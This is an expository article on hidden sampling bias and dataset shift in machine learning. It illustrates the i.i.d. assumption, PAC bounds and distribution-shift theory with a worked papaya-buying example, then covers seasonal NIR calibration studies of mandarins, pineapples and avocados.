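# Hidden bias in training samples: how season, choice of seller and local circumstances break the i.i.d. assumption

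## A fruit buyer's sample and what i.i.d. means

Learning from examples means forming a general rule from a limited number of observed cases and applying it to new ones. People do this when they learn which fruit to buy, and computer programs do it in machine learning. Either way, the rule can be trusted only as far as the new cases resemble the old ones. Statisticians usually express this resemblance by assuming that the examples and the future cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., meaning that no draw affects another and all draws come from the same distribution. Real examples often break this assumption because people collect them in particular months, from particular people and in particular places. When the resulting difference between the examples and the future cases depends on something that nobody recorded, it is a hidden bias.

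### The papaya problem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain the standard theory with papayas in *A Gentle Start*, a chapter of their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. A newcomer to a small Pacific island has never tasted a papaya and has to learn to tell which ones at the market are worth buying. Going by experience with other fruit, the newcomer looks at colour, from dark green to dark brown, and softness, from rock hard to mushy. The newcomer buys a few papayas, notes the colour and softness of each, eats them and writes down whether each was tasty.

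A papaya's colour and softness are its input, and whether it is tasty is its label. The papayas already eaten and their labels make up the training sample. The newcomer uses this sample to form a rule that gives a label for any input, including inputs not in the sample. The theory also needs a distribution, which the newcomer cannot see. It gives the probability of each combination of colour, softness and taste on the island. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David assume nothing about the shape of this distribution. They first suppose that colour and softness completely determine taste, but soon drop this assumption because two papayas that look and feel alike may well taste different.

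With x for the input and y for the label, the distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first factor is the mix of inputs, for example how much of the fruit on sale is soft. The second is the link from input to label, for example how often a soft papaya is tasty. Most problems with a sample come from a change in one of these factors.

A rule has two error rates. The sample error is the fraction of the training sample that the rule gets wrong, and it is the only one the learner can observe. The true error is the probability that the rule mislabels a fresh draw from the distribution, which is what matters to someone buying fruit. The two can differ widely. For example, a buyer could memorise every tasty papaya eaten so far and call all other papayas bad. That rule has a sample error of zero but, in the textbook's version, a true error of one half.

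### Independent, and identically distributed

The abbreviation i.i.d. covers two separate conditions. Draws are independent if, once the distribution is fixed, the taste of one papaya gives no clue to the taste of the next. They are identically distributed if the same probabilities apply to every draw in the sample.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose the newcomer picks one tree on the island at random and takes twenty papayas from it. Each papaya on its own is a fair draw from the island's fruit, if all trees bear equally. But all twenty grew in the same soil, so if the first is watery the rest probably are too, and the sample is much less informative than its size suggests. If the newcomer instead buys one papaya a month, each time from a stall chosen at random, the draws are independent, but the fruit in January may not have the same distribution as the fruit in July.

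The textbook's definition of true error also requires the rule to be measured on the same distribution that produced the sample. A buyer who tastes a random selection of dry-season papayas has an i.i.d. sample of dry-season papayas, and a problem arises only when the buyer applies the resulting rule in the rainy season. The target distribution is the distribution of the cases on which the rule will be used. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a failure of the i.i.d. assumption between the training and the test distribution. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collect at least six other names for the same idea and recommend "dataset shift" for any such difference.

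### Dry season and wet season

To put numbers on this, leave colour aside and let every papaya be either soft or firm. In the dry season 60% of the fruit on sale is soft. Of the soft fruit 90% is tasty, and of the firm fruit 20%. The newcomer settles on the rule "soft means tasty" and treats firm fruit as bad. The rule goes wrong on soft fruit that disappoints and on firm fruit that would have been good:

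0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.14

The rule's true error of 14% is the lowest possible for any rule based on softness alone, because it already picks the likelier label for each kind of fruit.

Suppose next that the growers start picking earlier, so that only 20% of the fruit is soft, while soft and firm papayas taste as they did before. The error becomes 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 18%. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs (which statisticians call covariates) changes but the link from input to label stays the same. The rule is still the best one available. It does worse only because firm fruit, on which it errs twice as often, is now more common.

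Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk that goes with a given habit. Storkey therefore argues that a correct model of the link needs no adjustment under this kind of change, called covariate shift. A model too simple to capture the link may need refitting, because the version that fits best depends on which inputs are common.

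The rule does worse in the wet season. The mix is back to 60% soft fruit, but rain has made the soft fruit watery, and only 30% of it is tasty. Firm fruit is unchanged, with 20% tasty. The rule now errs on 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 50% of papayas, which is no better than tossing a coin, while calling every papaya bad would err on only 26%. This is conditional shift, a change in the link between softness and taste.

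| | Share of fruit that is soft | Soft fruit that is tasty | Firm fruit that is tasty | Error of "soft means tasty" | Lowest error possible from softness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry season | 60% | 90% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Dry season, early picking | 20% | 90% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Wet season | 60% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 26% |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate a change in the link as the hardest of the common shifts to handle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes the more general point that no method can be robust against arbitrary changes in the link, because they happen outside what the learner can access. The buyer could not learn the 30% figure from a dry-season notebook, however carefully kept.

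In base-rate shift, the share of each label changes while what each class looks like stays the same. Storkey's example is a spam filter. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that a certain word occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. A message containing the word is then spam with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), about 89%. If spam falls to a tenth of all mail and the word stays as common in each class, the probability drops to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), about 47%. A filter that deletes every message containing the word now deletes more legitimate mail than spam.

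In the spam example the link from input to label moved too, from 89% to 47%, although neither spammers nor honest writers changed their habits. The overlap also runs in the other direction. When the growers pick early, the share of tasty fruit on the whole island falls from 62% to 34%, so someone who counted only good and bad papayas might report a change in the base rate. (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* has a separate name, "mixed" covariate shift, for cases where the share of labels moves along with the inputs.)

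Moreno-Torres and colleagues try to separate the categories by asking what causes what. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and base-rate shift for problems where the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Papayas do not fit either description very well, because softness and taste do not cause each other. Ripeness and rain presumably affect both.

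The names for these shifts vary between papers. Base-rate shift is also called prior probability shift, label shift and target shift, as *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes, and conditional shift is more often called "concept shift" or "concept drift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that one published definition of covariate shift requires the link to change, while others require it to stay fixed.

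### What changes if somebody writes down the season

The wet season counted as conditional shift because the notebook had a column for softness and none for the season. Add that column and the classification changes. The input is now a pair, such as "soft, dry" or "soft, wet", and the link from each pair to the label is constant all year round: 90% for soft fruit in the dry season, 30% for soft fruit in the wet season, 20% for firm fruit in either. Between a dry-season sample and a wet-season shopping trip only the mix of pairs differs, which makes it a covariate shift. The papayas are the same in both descriptions. One line of arithmetic connects them:

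P(tasty | soft) = P(dry | soft) × 0.9 + P(wet | soft) × 0.3

Without the season column, the buyer sees only the left-hand side, which falls from 0.9 to 0.3 as the weights on the right move from all dry to all wet. Nothing in the buyer's data explains the drop. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, call an unrecorded circumstance of this sort a hidden context. Their examples include the seasons, which can radically alter the rules for predicting the weather, and place, since "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa.

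Recording the season helps only if the sample covers both seasons, because a buyer who has sampled only dry-season fruit can't learn from it how to choose in the wet season. Suppose half the sample comes from each season. A buyer who doesn't record the season finds that 60% of soft fruit is tasty, keeps the old rule and misjudges 32% of papayas over the year. A buyer who records it learns to choose soft fruit in the dry season and reject everything in the wet season, and misjudges 20%.

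Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrated the same kind of problem with census data. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, deliberately leaving out education. The model was right for 70% of West Virginians but only 61% of Marylanders. Marylanders tend to have more education, which affects employment, so without that column the remaining inputs were related to employment differently in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model, still on West Virginian data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Because they created the gap by leaving out education, the experiment is good evidence for the mechanism but not much evidence of how common it is. The repair presumably worked because West Virginia has people at most levels of education, whereas a dry-season notebook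 has no wet days.

According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), the usual change in image recognition is in the mix of inputs, because people label pictures consistently. In tables of recorded attributes, changes in the link between inputs and label are widespread, which the paper attributes to missing variables and to hidden factors that influence both the inputs and the label. A fruit buyer's notebook with only a column or two about papayas probably leaves out such variables too.

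*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) shows that a single hidden factor can also produce several kinds of shift at once. When an unrecorded variable affects both inputs and label, a change in it can alter the mix of inputs, the share of each label, the look of each class, and the relationship between inputs and label. If the rain made papayas softer as well as more watery, the wet season would be such a case. The relationship stays fixed within each value of the hidden variable, but nobody can see this in the recorded data. Whether the wet season counts as "covariate shift" or "conditional shift" therefore depends on which columns were recorded.

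### Bad luck and bias

A sample can mislead even when the i.i.d. assumption holds. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine an island where 70% of papayas are tasty and a newcomer happens to taste only bad ones. The newcomer may well conclude that all papayas are bad, and will be wrong about 70% of them. This error comes from bad luck, and a larger sample makes it less likely. With five independent draws, the chance of tasting only bad papayas is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about one in 400. With ten, it is about six in a million. The theory's guarantee depends on this probability shrinking as the sample grows.

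Tasting more fruit does not correct a biased sample. Suppose a buyer will shop in the wet season but has tasted papayas only in the dry season. After 100 soft papayas, the buyer's estimate of the share that are tasty will usually lie between 84% and 96%. After 10,000, it will usually lie within about half a percentage point of 90%. In the wet season the share is 30%, so the extra 9,900 papayas bring the estimate no closer to the figure the buyer needs, and they remove the uncertainty that might have made the buyer careful.

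Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace most mismatches between sample and target to two causes, a biased way of collecting examples and a change of time or place between collection and use. A sampling condition is any circumstance of collection that affects which examples the learner sees, and a fruit buyer meets at least three. The season matters when the buyer does all the tasting in one part of the year and the shopping in another. The seller matters because the buyer can taste only the papayas the seller chose to put on the stall. The place matters because softness may be a good sign of taste in one valley, with its own soil and variety of papaya, and a poor one in the next.

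## What the i.i.d. assumption guarantees and how it fails

If the papayas a buyer tastes are i.i.d. draws from the fruit the buyer will later choose among, a rule's sample error is probably close to its true error. Learning theory quantifies both "probably" and "close". Leslie Valiant introduced this kind of guarantee in 1984 as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The proof for a finite set of rules takes only a few lines of algebra, and *Understanding Machine Learning* gives it in full.

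### From one rule to a thousand

Suppose the buyer settled on a rule before tasting anything, such as "soft means tasty", and let p be its true error. Each papaya scores 1 if the rule gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and the sample error is the average of these m scores. Because the papayas are identically distributed, all drawn from the target distribution, each score has an expected value of p, and so does their average.

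The rest of the argument shows that the average rarely strays far from p. Subtract p from each score, call the results X₁ to Xₘ, and call their average X̄. A quantity that is never negative can only rarely be many times larger than its expected value (Markov's inequality), so for any positive number λ

P(X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λε) × E[e^(λX̄)]

where E stands for the expected value. The exponential of an average is a product with one factor per papaya. If the papayas are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values:

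E[e^(λX̄)] = E[e^(λX₁/m)] × … × E[e^(λXₘ/m)]

This is the step that uses independence. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8m²), because each score is either 0 or 1. Multiplying the m factors together and choosing λ = 4mε leaves e^(−2mε²). The same reasoning covers an average that is too low, which doubles the figure:

P(|sample error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sample error on 1,000 papayas differs from the true error by more than five percentage points is at most 2e^(−5), or about 1.3%.

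Buyers usually choose the rule after the tasting, though, and choose whichever did best. Among many candidates, one may do well by luck. The union bound deals with this: the chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For a set H containing |H| rules, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2|H|e^(−2mε²). With 1,000 rules and 1,000 papayas this comes to about 13, which is no limit on a probability at all, so the buyer needs more fruit. Requiring the figure to be at most δ and solving for m gives

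m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the sample size is ln(200,000) / 0.005 = 12.206 / 0.005, or 2,442 papayas after rounding up. With at least 99% probability, every rule then has a sample error within five percentage points of its true error. In that case, the true error of the rule that did best on the sample is at most ten percentage points higher than that of the best rule in the set, because the first rule's sample error may be five points too low and the best rule's five points too high.

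The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a million rules would need just 3,823 papayas. Halving ε to 0.025 instead has a larger effect, raising the number to 9,765. The textbook points out that even the set of all rules that C++ programs of up to a billion bits can carry out is finite. The formula gives about 140 billion examples for that set, so a finite set can still require an impractical number of examples. However, the formula is designed to hold for even the worst distribution, and many real problems need fewer examples.

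If some rule in the set never errs, a simpler argument applies. A rule with a true error above ε classifies m independent papayas all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For the same 1,000 rules, 231 papayas are enough to be 99% sure that every rule that classifies them all correctly has a true error of at most 5%.

### Ten crates

Suppose the buyer tastes 1,000 papayas from ten crates of 100, each packed in a different orchard. The buyer picks the crates at random, so the sample error is still right on average, but papayas from the same orchard tend to resemble each other. Let the correlation between two papayas in the same crate be 0.2, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always alike.

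The average of m independent scores has a variance of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single score. In the crates, each papaya also shares a covariance of 0.2σ² with each of the 99 others around it, and these add up:

variance of the average = (σ²/m) × (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 20.8 × σ²/m

Survey statisticians call the factor of 20.8 the design effect. Dividing 1,000 by it gives an effective sample size of about 48, so the buyer knows about as much as someone who tasted 48 independent papayas. If 62% of the island's fruit is tasty, the 95% margin of error for the buyer's estimate is 14 percentage points either way, whereas a buyer who treated the papayas as independent would calculate a margin of three points.

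| Crates | Papayas from each | Papayas tasted | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20.8 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200.8 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Tasting ten times as much fruit from the same ten crates adds less than two papayas' worth of information. Spreading the original thousand over 100 crates multiplies the effective size by more than seven. The buyer also has to get the figure of 0.2 from somewhere, and ten crates are not many to estimate it from. (Crates distort tests too if papayas from one crate land in both the training and the test part, and a grouped split prevents this.)

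The design effect corrects the variance, but the guarantee for 1,000 rules needs a replacement for Hoeffding's inequality. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, survey results for cases where one knows which examples may depend on each other but not how strongly. Draw a dot for each papaya and a line between any two from the same crate. Then colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. This takes 100 colours, and each colour contains ten papayas from ten different crates, which are independent. Svante Janson showed in 2004 that a version of Hoeffding's inequality survives if one divides the sample size by the number of colours (strictly, by a fractional version of that number, which here is also 100). *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) offers another proof, and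 for scores between 0 and 1 the inequality reads

P(average exceeds its expected value by ε or more) ≤ e^(−2ε²m/χ)

where χ is the number of colours. For the crates, m/χ is 1,000/100, so the effective size drops to ten. This is lower than 48 because it allows for the worst case, in which all the papayas in a crate taste the same. With ten in place of m, the margin for 1,000 rules is 78 percentage points, which is useless. To get back to five points the buyer would need 2,442 crates. One papaya from each would do.

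### What theory for dependent data can still promise

Dependence over time is often easier to handle because it fades. Today's weather helps predict tomorrow's much more than next month's. Probability theorists call a process "mixing" if its past and distant future become nearly independent as the gap grows. The standard technique, published by Bin Yu in 1994, is to cut the record into blocks long enough that well-separated ones are almost independent, then use the number of blocks as the sample size instead of the number of observations.

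*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives a formula for counting the blocks in a record of a process that switches at random between two states. Suppose that dry and wet spells alternate and that each day the current spell has a 5% chance of ending. The formula then gives a block length of 77 days, so a record of 1,000 days contains only 12 blocks.

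Much of the i.i.d. theory still holds when the effective sample size replaces the number of observations. Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2025) prove this in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* for a wide range of regression models, including a simple neural network. The error of the rule that best fits the data approaches the lowest achievable error at the classical rate, calculated with the effective sample size.

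The effective size is hard to know in practice. A common rough method divides the length of the record by the time it takes for observations to become nearly independent of earlier ones. But according to *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (2025), nobody can quantify that time for largely unknown processes. Zhang and Amini prefer graphs for much the same reason, since it is usually easier to tell whether two examples are related than how strongly. The theorem of Amorino and colleagues also requires a stationary process, one whose distribution stays the same over time. It relaxes independence but still assumes identical distribution, so it doesn't cover a buyer who moves from the dry season to the wet.

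Some dependence never fades, as with the twenty papayas from a single tree in the previous section. If their correlation is again 0.2, they are equivalent to about four independent draws from the island's fruit, and more fruit from the same tree would never raise that number above five. In *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, Shalizi and Kontorovich consider processes that first pick one source at random and then draw everything from it. A single run of such a process, however long, carries information about only that source. They propose making that source alone the learner's target, because the future cases will come from it too. They prove that with this target the learner needs no more examples than if the source had been known from the start.

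Whether their argument helps depends on the buyer's plans. The twenty papayas are twenty independent draws for someone who will always pick from that tree, but they give someone who will shop all over the island only as much information as four independent draws. A dataset therefore has no single effective sample size, because the size also depends on the population the dataset is used to learn about.

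### A change of season

Suppose the papayas are independent again, but the season changes between the tasting and the shopping. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the dry-season sample, so the sample error is likely to be close to the dry-season error of 14%. But the buyer will be shopping in the wet season, when the error is 50%.

How far apart can two such errors be? The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. When there are only a few possible outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. "The rule gets this papaya wrong" is an event, so its probability cannot change by more than this distance:

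|error on target − error on sample's distribution| ≤ total variation distance

For papayas there are four outcomes:

| | Dry season | Dry season, early picking | Wet season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft and tasty | 54% | 18% | 18% |
| Soft and bad | 6% | 2% | 42% |
| Firm and tasty | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Firm and bad | 32% | 64% | 32% |
| Distance from the dry season | 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Change in the error of "soft means tasty" | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

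Between the dry and the wet season, 36% of all papayas move from "soft and tasty" to "soft and bad". The total variation distance is therefore half of 0.36 + 0.36, or 0.36. The rule's error also rises by 0.36, from 0.14 to 0.50, so the bound holds with equality. This happens because the rule calls all soft fruit tasty, which is right for every papaya that moved before the shift and wrong after it.

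Early picking moves the distribution slightly further, by 0.40, but the error rises by only 0.04, because most of the papayas that changed went from one kind the rule labels correctly to another it also labels correctly. The distance therefore limits how much the error can rise but doesn't determine how much it does. The error can even fall. A buyer who calls every papaya bad is wrong about 62% of them in the dry season and 26% in the wet season.

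With both sources of error in one formula, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every rule in the set:

target error ≤ sample error + √(ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m)) + total variation distance

For 1,000 rules and δ = 0.01, the middle term is 0.05 with 2,442 papayas and 0.0025 with a million. The last term is 0.36 in both cases, because m does not appear in it. (For the same reason a very large survey can still be badly off.)

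*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a related bound that splits the shift into two parts: the total variation distance between the two mixes of inputs, and the average difference between the two links from input to label. Neither depends on the number of training examples. For the wet season, the first part is zero and the second is 0.60 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.36. For early picking, the first part is 0.40 and the second is zero.

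Total variation is a crude measure when each example has many columns, because almost any difference between two datasets then makes them easy to tell apart. This pushes the distance towards 1 and makes the bound uninformative. Tian credits this line of theory to Ben-David and coauthors. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) considers a learner with plenty of labelled examples from one source and few or none from the target. Its measure of distance counts only differences that matter to the rules under consideration. The measure is based on the pair of rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between the two distributions. Poudel shows that half of this measure never exceeds the total variation distance. One can estimate the measure without labels by training a classifier to tell examples of the two distributions apart.

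Because the measure doesn't use labels, it can miss a difference between the seasons. In the wet season 60% of the fruit is soft, as before, so a classifier that uses only softness cannot tell the seasons apart and the measure is zero. The bound remains valid only because it includes another term, the lowest total error that any single rule achieves on the two distributions. For the papayas this term is 0.14 + 0.50 = 0.64, and calculating it requires tasting wet-season fruit.

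### Why a better method does not help

A better learning method cannot remove the problem either. Two islands could have the same dry season but differ in the wet season, when 30% of soft fruit is tasty on the first island and 90% on the second. A dry-season notebook could have come from either island, so any method will produce the same rule on both. A buyer who calls soft fruit tasty errs on 50% of papayas on the first island, where the lowest possible error is 26%. A buyer who rejects soft fruit errs on 62% on the second, where the lowest possible error is 14%. Even a buyer who mixes the two policies at random, in the best proportion, ends up 16 points above the lowest possible error on one of the islands. Poudel proves a general result with a similar pair of worlds. The unavoidable error does not shrink as the sample grows, and it falls only when examples from the other state start to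 arrive.

According to an exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning*, if the examples are independent but each comes from its own distribution, a guarantee still holds for the average of those distributions. The exercise covers the case where some rule in the set never errs. A buyer who tastes fruit evenly throughout the year can therefore trust the sample for the year as a whole. The yearly error of 32% for "soft means tasty" is such an average, and it does not show how much worse the rule does in the wet season.

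If the proportions of the seasons differ between sample and target, the resulting gap follows exactly from an identity that Poudel derives for calm and crisis periods in markets. With seasons in their place, it reads

target error − sample-mix error = (wet share of target − wet share of sample) × (wet error − dry error)

Suppose 10% of the tasting and 50% of the shopping fall in the wet season, and the rule's accuracy differs by 36 percentage points between seasons. Its accuracy in tasting and in shopping then differs by (0.50 − 0.10) × 0.36, or 14.4 percentage points. This gap disappears if the wet-season shares match or if the rule works equally well in both seasons.

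Poudel tested the approach on 25 years of global share indices. A penalty computed from the share of crisis periods that actually followed tracked the real gaps well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A penalty computed from the training data alone showed no significant correlation, because one cannot tell from that data when the next crisis will come. The theory is thus more useful for explaining a failure afterwards than for predicting one. Poudel also infers that when the penalty is high, all models in a class get worse together, so changing the model will not help and one should fix the training mix instead. The papaya example suggests that this goes too far. The limit is the same for every rule, but calling every papaya bad works much better in the wet season than in the dry, so switching to that rule can help, although it is hard to know this in advance.

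### An argument about the textbook

A reviewer of *Understanding Machine Learning* wrote online that, with unlimited computing power, practically every yes-or-no classification task is learnable from a fairly small set of examples. A commenter objected that PAC learning makes a "silent assumption" that the data have no spurious correlations, so that a model that can fit the training data without some hidden variable will not need that variable for new data either. The reviewer answered that this is the i.i.d. assumption and that the theory states it openly. The proofs hold under that assumption, though one can dispute whether it is realistic.

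The reviewer is right about the textbook, which states the assumption in its own paragraph before proving anything. But the review's sweeping sentence left it out, and the reviewer added a disclaimer after the exchange. The commenter's description of the assumption is also slightly off, because i.i.d. sampling does not rule out spurious correlations. If softness goes with good taste only because both depend on the weather, a rule that predicts taste from softness will keep working as long as future cases come from the same distribution. The correlation becomes a problem when the distribution changes. The union bound already covers correlations that arise by chance in a small sample.

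The commenter also said that i.i.d. problems are either solved, like predicting the tides, or short of data, boring or imaginary, and argued that in organisms, stock markets and traffic all the variables are correlated. But the i.i.d. assumption concerns the relation between one example and the next, and it allows any amount of correlation among the columns of a single example. A papaya's colour and softness, for instance, can be closely linked in an i.i.d. sample. Stock markets and traffic are stronger objections, but the reason is that today's prices depend on yesterday's and drivers react to each other.

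Another reply called the claim much too strong and gave video classification as a counterexample. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, but one can treat each whole video as a single example, just as one can count crates instead of papayas. This also shrinks the sample, since a million frames from 100 videos become 100 examples. It can restore independence if the videos are unrelated to each other. But if they all come from one camera or one summer and the rule has to work elsewhere, the training examples still won't have the same distribution as the new ones.

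Recent experience in image recognition shows that the commenter was wrong to call i.i.d. problems dull, but had a point that the harder problems lie outside the i.i.d. setting. Sara Beery, lecturing at MIT in the autumn of 2024, described simple categorisation on datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as more or less solved. It was an interesting problem for many years, and researchers made progress on it by training and testing on similar pictures. Beery called generalising to data outside the training distribution one of the biggest open challenges in the field.

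## Season: samples that cover too little time

The importance of a sample covering only a few months depends on what kind of change occurs over time, and a short record is often too little to identify that kind.

Suppose a papaya buyer tastes soft fruit throughout one year and finds 90% of it tasty in the dry season and 30% in the wet. Perhaps rain makes the fruit watery every year. But the growers may also have switched for good to a more watery variety just as the rains began, or a storm may have spoilt that one crop. Each explanation fits the notebook equally well, but the forecasts for the next year differ:

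| Cause of the drop | First dry season | First wet season | Second dry season | Second wet season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring season | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Lasting change | 90% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One-off event | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

The second dry season can rule out a lasting change, but the buyer has to wait for the second wet season to find out whether the rain or the storm caused the difference. That takes two full years even in this simple example, and it usually takes longer in practice because real percentages also vary from year to year for no obvious reason.

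If the change is seasonal, old data stay useful. Last year's wet-season papayas are a better guide to the coming wet season than last month's dry-season ones, so the sample should cover the whole cycle, preferably several times, with dates recorded. If the change is lasting (usually called drift in machine learning), old examples lose their value and the buyer needs a continuing supply of recent ones. A one-off event is harder to prepare for, because the past may contain nothing like it. The buyer can only watch for signs that the rule has stopped working and then taste new fruit. Afterwards it helps to mark the data from the event, since they could distort the rule for ordinary years.

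### Ten thousand papayas from one wet season

Suppose next that the wet season does recur, but that some wet seasons are worse than others. On average 30% of the soft fruit is tasty, and this share varies between years with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A buyer wants to estimate the long-run average from N papayas spread evenly over S wet seasons. The variance of the estimate has two parts:

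variance = τ²/S + w/N

Here τ is the standard deviation between years, 0.10, and w is the variance among papayas of the same season, which comes to 0.20. More fruit shrinks only the second part. The square root of the total gives the typical error, in percentage points:

| Wet seasons covered | 100 papayas in total | 10,000 papayas in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

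A buyer therefore learns more about wet seasons in general from 100 papayas picked over five wet seasons than from 10,000 picked in one. Seasons are like the crates in the previous section, except that a buyer can get more crates tomorrow but has to wait a year for another wet season.

A single season also gives no information about τ. The buyer with 10,000 papayas from one wet season would calculate a typical error of about half a point, when the real one is 10 points, and could not correct this from anything in the notebook. Two seasons give one difference, which allows only a very rough estimate of how much years vary.

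Counting a season as one observation is only roughly right. For a question about that season alone, every papaya counts, as with the single tree earlier. Every papaya also counts towards estimating anything that stays constant from year to year, such as the share of firm fruit that is tasty (20% in the papaya example), although the buyer would need several years to find out that it is constant. If neighbouring years resemble each other, say because a wet spell lasts several years, a further season adds less than one full observation.

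### Instruments that measure sugar with light

Fruit packers face the buyer's problem on a much larger scale. They cannot taste every fruit, so some use instruments that shine near-infrared (NIR) light into the fruit and record how much of each wavelength comes out. Sugar and water absorb different wavelengths. To calibrate the instrument, researchers scan some fruit, cut them open to measure the sugar, and fit a formula that predicts the sugar from the light. The spectrum is the input, in place of colour and softness, and the measured sugar is the label.

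The closest match to the papayas is a study of pineapples, *Robustness of NIR calibrations for soluble solids in intact melon and pineapple* (Guthrie and Wedding, 1998), which found that a formula for sugar did not carry over between the summer and winter growing seasons. A formula fitted to fruit from three harvest dates together worked reasonably well on fruit from all of those dates, but this was an easier test because it included no new harvest dates.

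In most later studies "season" means a year's harvest, so they compare one year with another and not summer with winter. Guthrie, Reid and Walsh (2005), in *Assessment of internal quality attributes of mandarin fruit*, tested formulas for mandarins on fruit from new harvest days, new localities and new seasons. They scored each kind of change with a signal-to-noise statistic:

S/N = 20 × log₁₀(mean error / standard deviation of the errors)

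A high value means that the error was about the same for every new lot of fruit. The underlying errors are in a thesis, Guthrie (2005), *Robustness of NIR Calibrations for Assessing Fruit Quality*, in percentage points of soluble solids, which are mostly sugar:

| What was new about the fruit | Lots tested | Mean error | Smallest and largest error | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest day (same tree) | 5 | 0.49 | 0.41 and 0.53 | 19.8 |
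| Locality (same season) | 3 | 0.78 | 0.59 and 0.95 | 12.7 |
| Season | 4 | 3.64 | 0.77 and 6.76 | 3.8 |

(The published abstract gives 20 for locality and 13 for harvest day, the reverse of the thesis's table. The season figure also seems to come from a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. With the formula behind the other two it would be 2.6.)

The statistic measures how consistent the instrument is across lots, not how accurate it is, so an instrument that was equally inaccurate on every lot would score very well. Here the mean errors support the same conclusion more directly. Sugar content within a lot typically varied by only about one point around the lot's average. Assigning every fruit the known average of its lot would have been more accurate than using the instrument on three of the four lots in the season test.

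The instrument also failed in different ways from year to year. For the 2000 lot, nearly all of the error was a constant offset of about two points. The formula still ranked the fruit roughly correctly, and subtracting the offset would have left an error of less than half a point. For the 2001 lot, the predictions had almost no relation to the real sugar content. In 2004 the error was a modest 0.77.

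The headline figures make the size of the seasonal effect look more certain than it is, because the lots in the season test came from different localities as well as different years. One of the four test lots was from 1999, the same year as the fruit used to fit the formula, yet it had the second-largest error, 4.94 points, which a change of year cannot explain. Guthrie calls the cause of the decline unclear and found no obvious change in the lamp or the detector. The thesis suggests that the fruit itself differed, for example in cell size, porosity or chemical make-up, which would make the bias a hidden one.

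Adding a few fruit from the new lot to the training sample greatly reduced the error. In one trial, a formula fitted to 307 mandarins had an error of 1.1 points on a new lot, and adding ten fruit from that lot brought the error down to 0.45. Over several trials about 20 fruit were enough, and it hardly mattered how the researchers picked them. Guthrie infers that fruit vary little within a lot compared with the difference between lots, and suggests that the fitting procedure may treat the old fruit and the new as essentially two "points". This correction can only be made after the new harvest begins, and it needs new measurements each time. Researchers are still looking for good ways to do it. *Calibrating the prediction model of soluble solids content and firmness in kiwifruit* (2025), for instance, compares four methods of adjusting a model from one year to another.

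Another approach is to sample more seasons beforehand. *Effects of seasonal variability on FT-NIR prediction of dry matter content* (Wedding, Wright and colleagues, 2013) tested this on avocados over three years. Dry matter, the part of the fruit that is not water, shows how mature an avocado is. Formulas fitted to one season had errors between 2.63 and 5.00 percentage points on a season they had not seen. With two seasons in the training sample, the largest error on the third was half as big, at 2.50, and the smallest was only slightly lower, at 2.18. Three years allow only three such tests, so the narrow range may be partly luck. A formula fitted to all three seasons had an error of 1.43, but the test fruit came from those same seasons, so this is weak evidence of how accurate it would be in a fourth.

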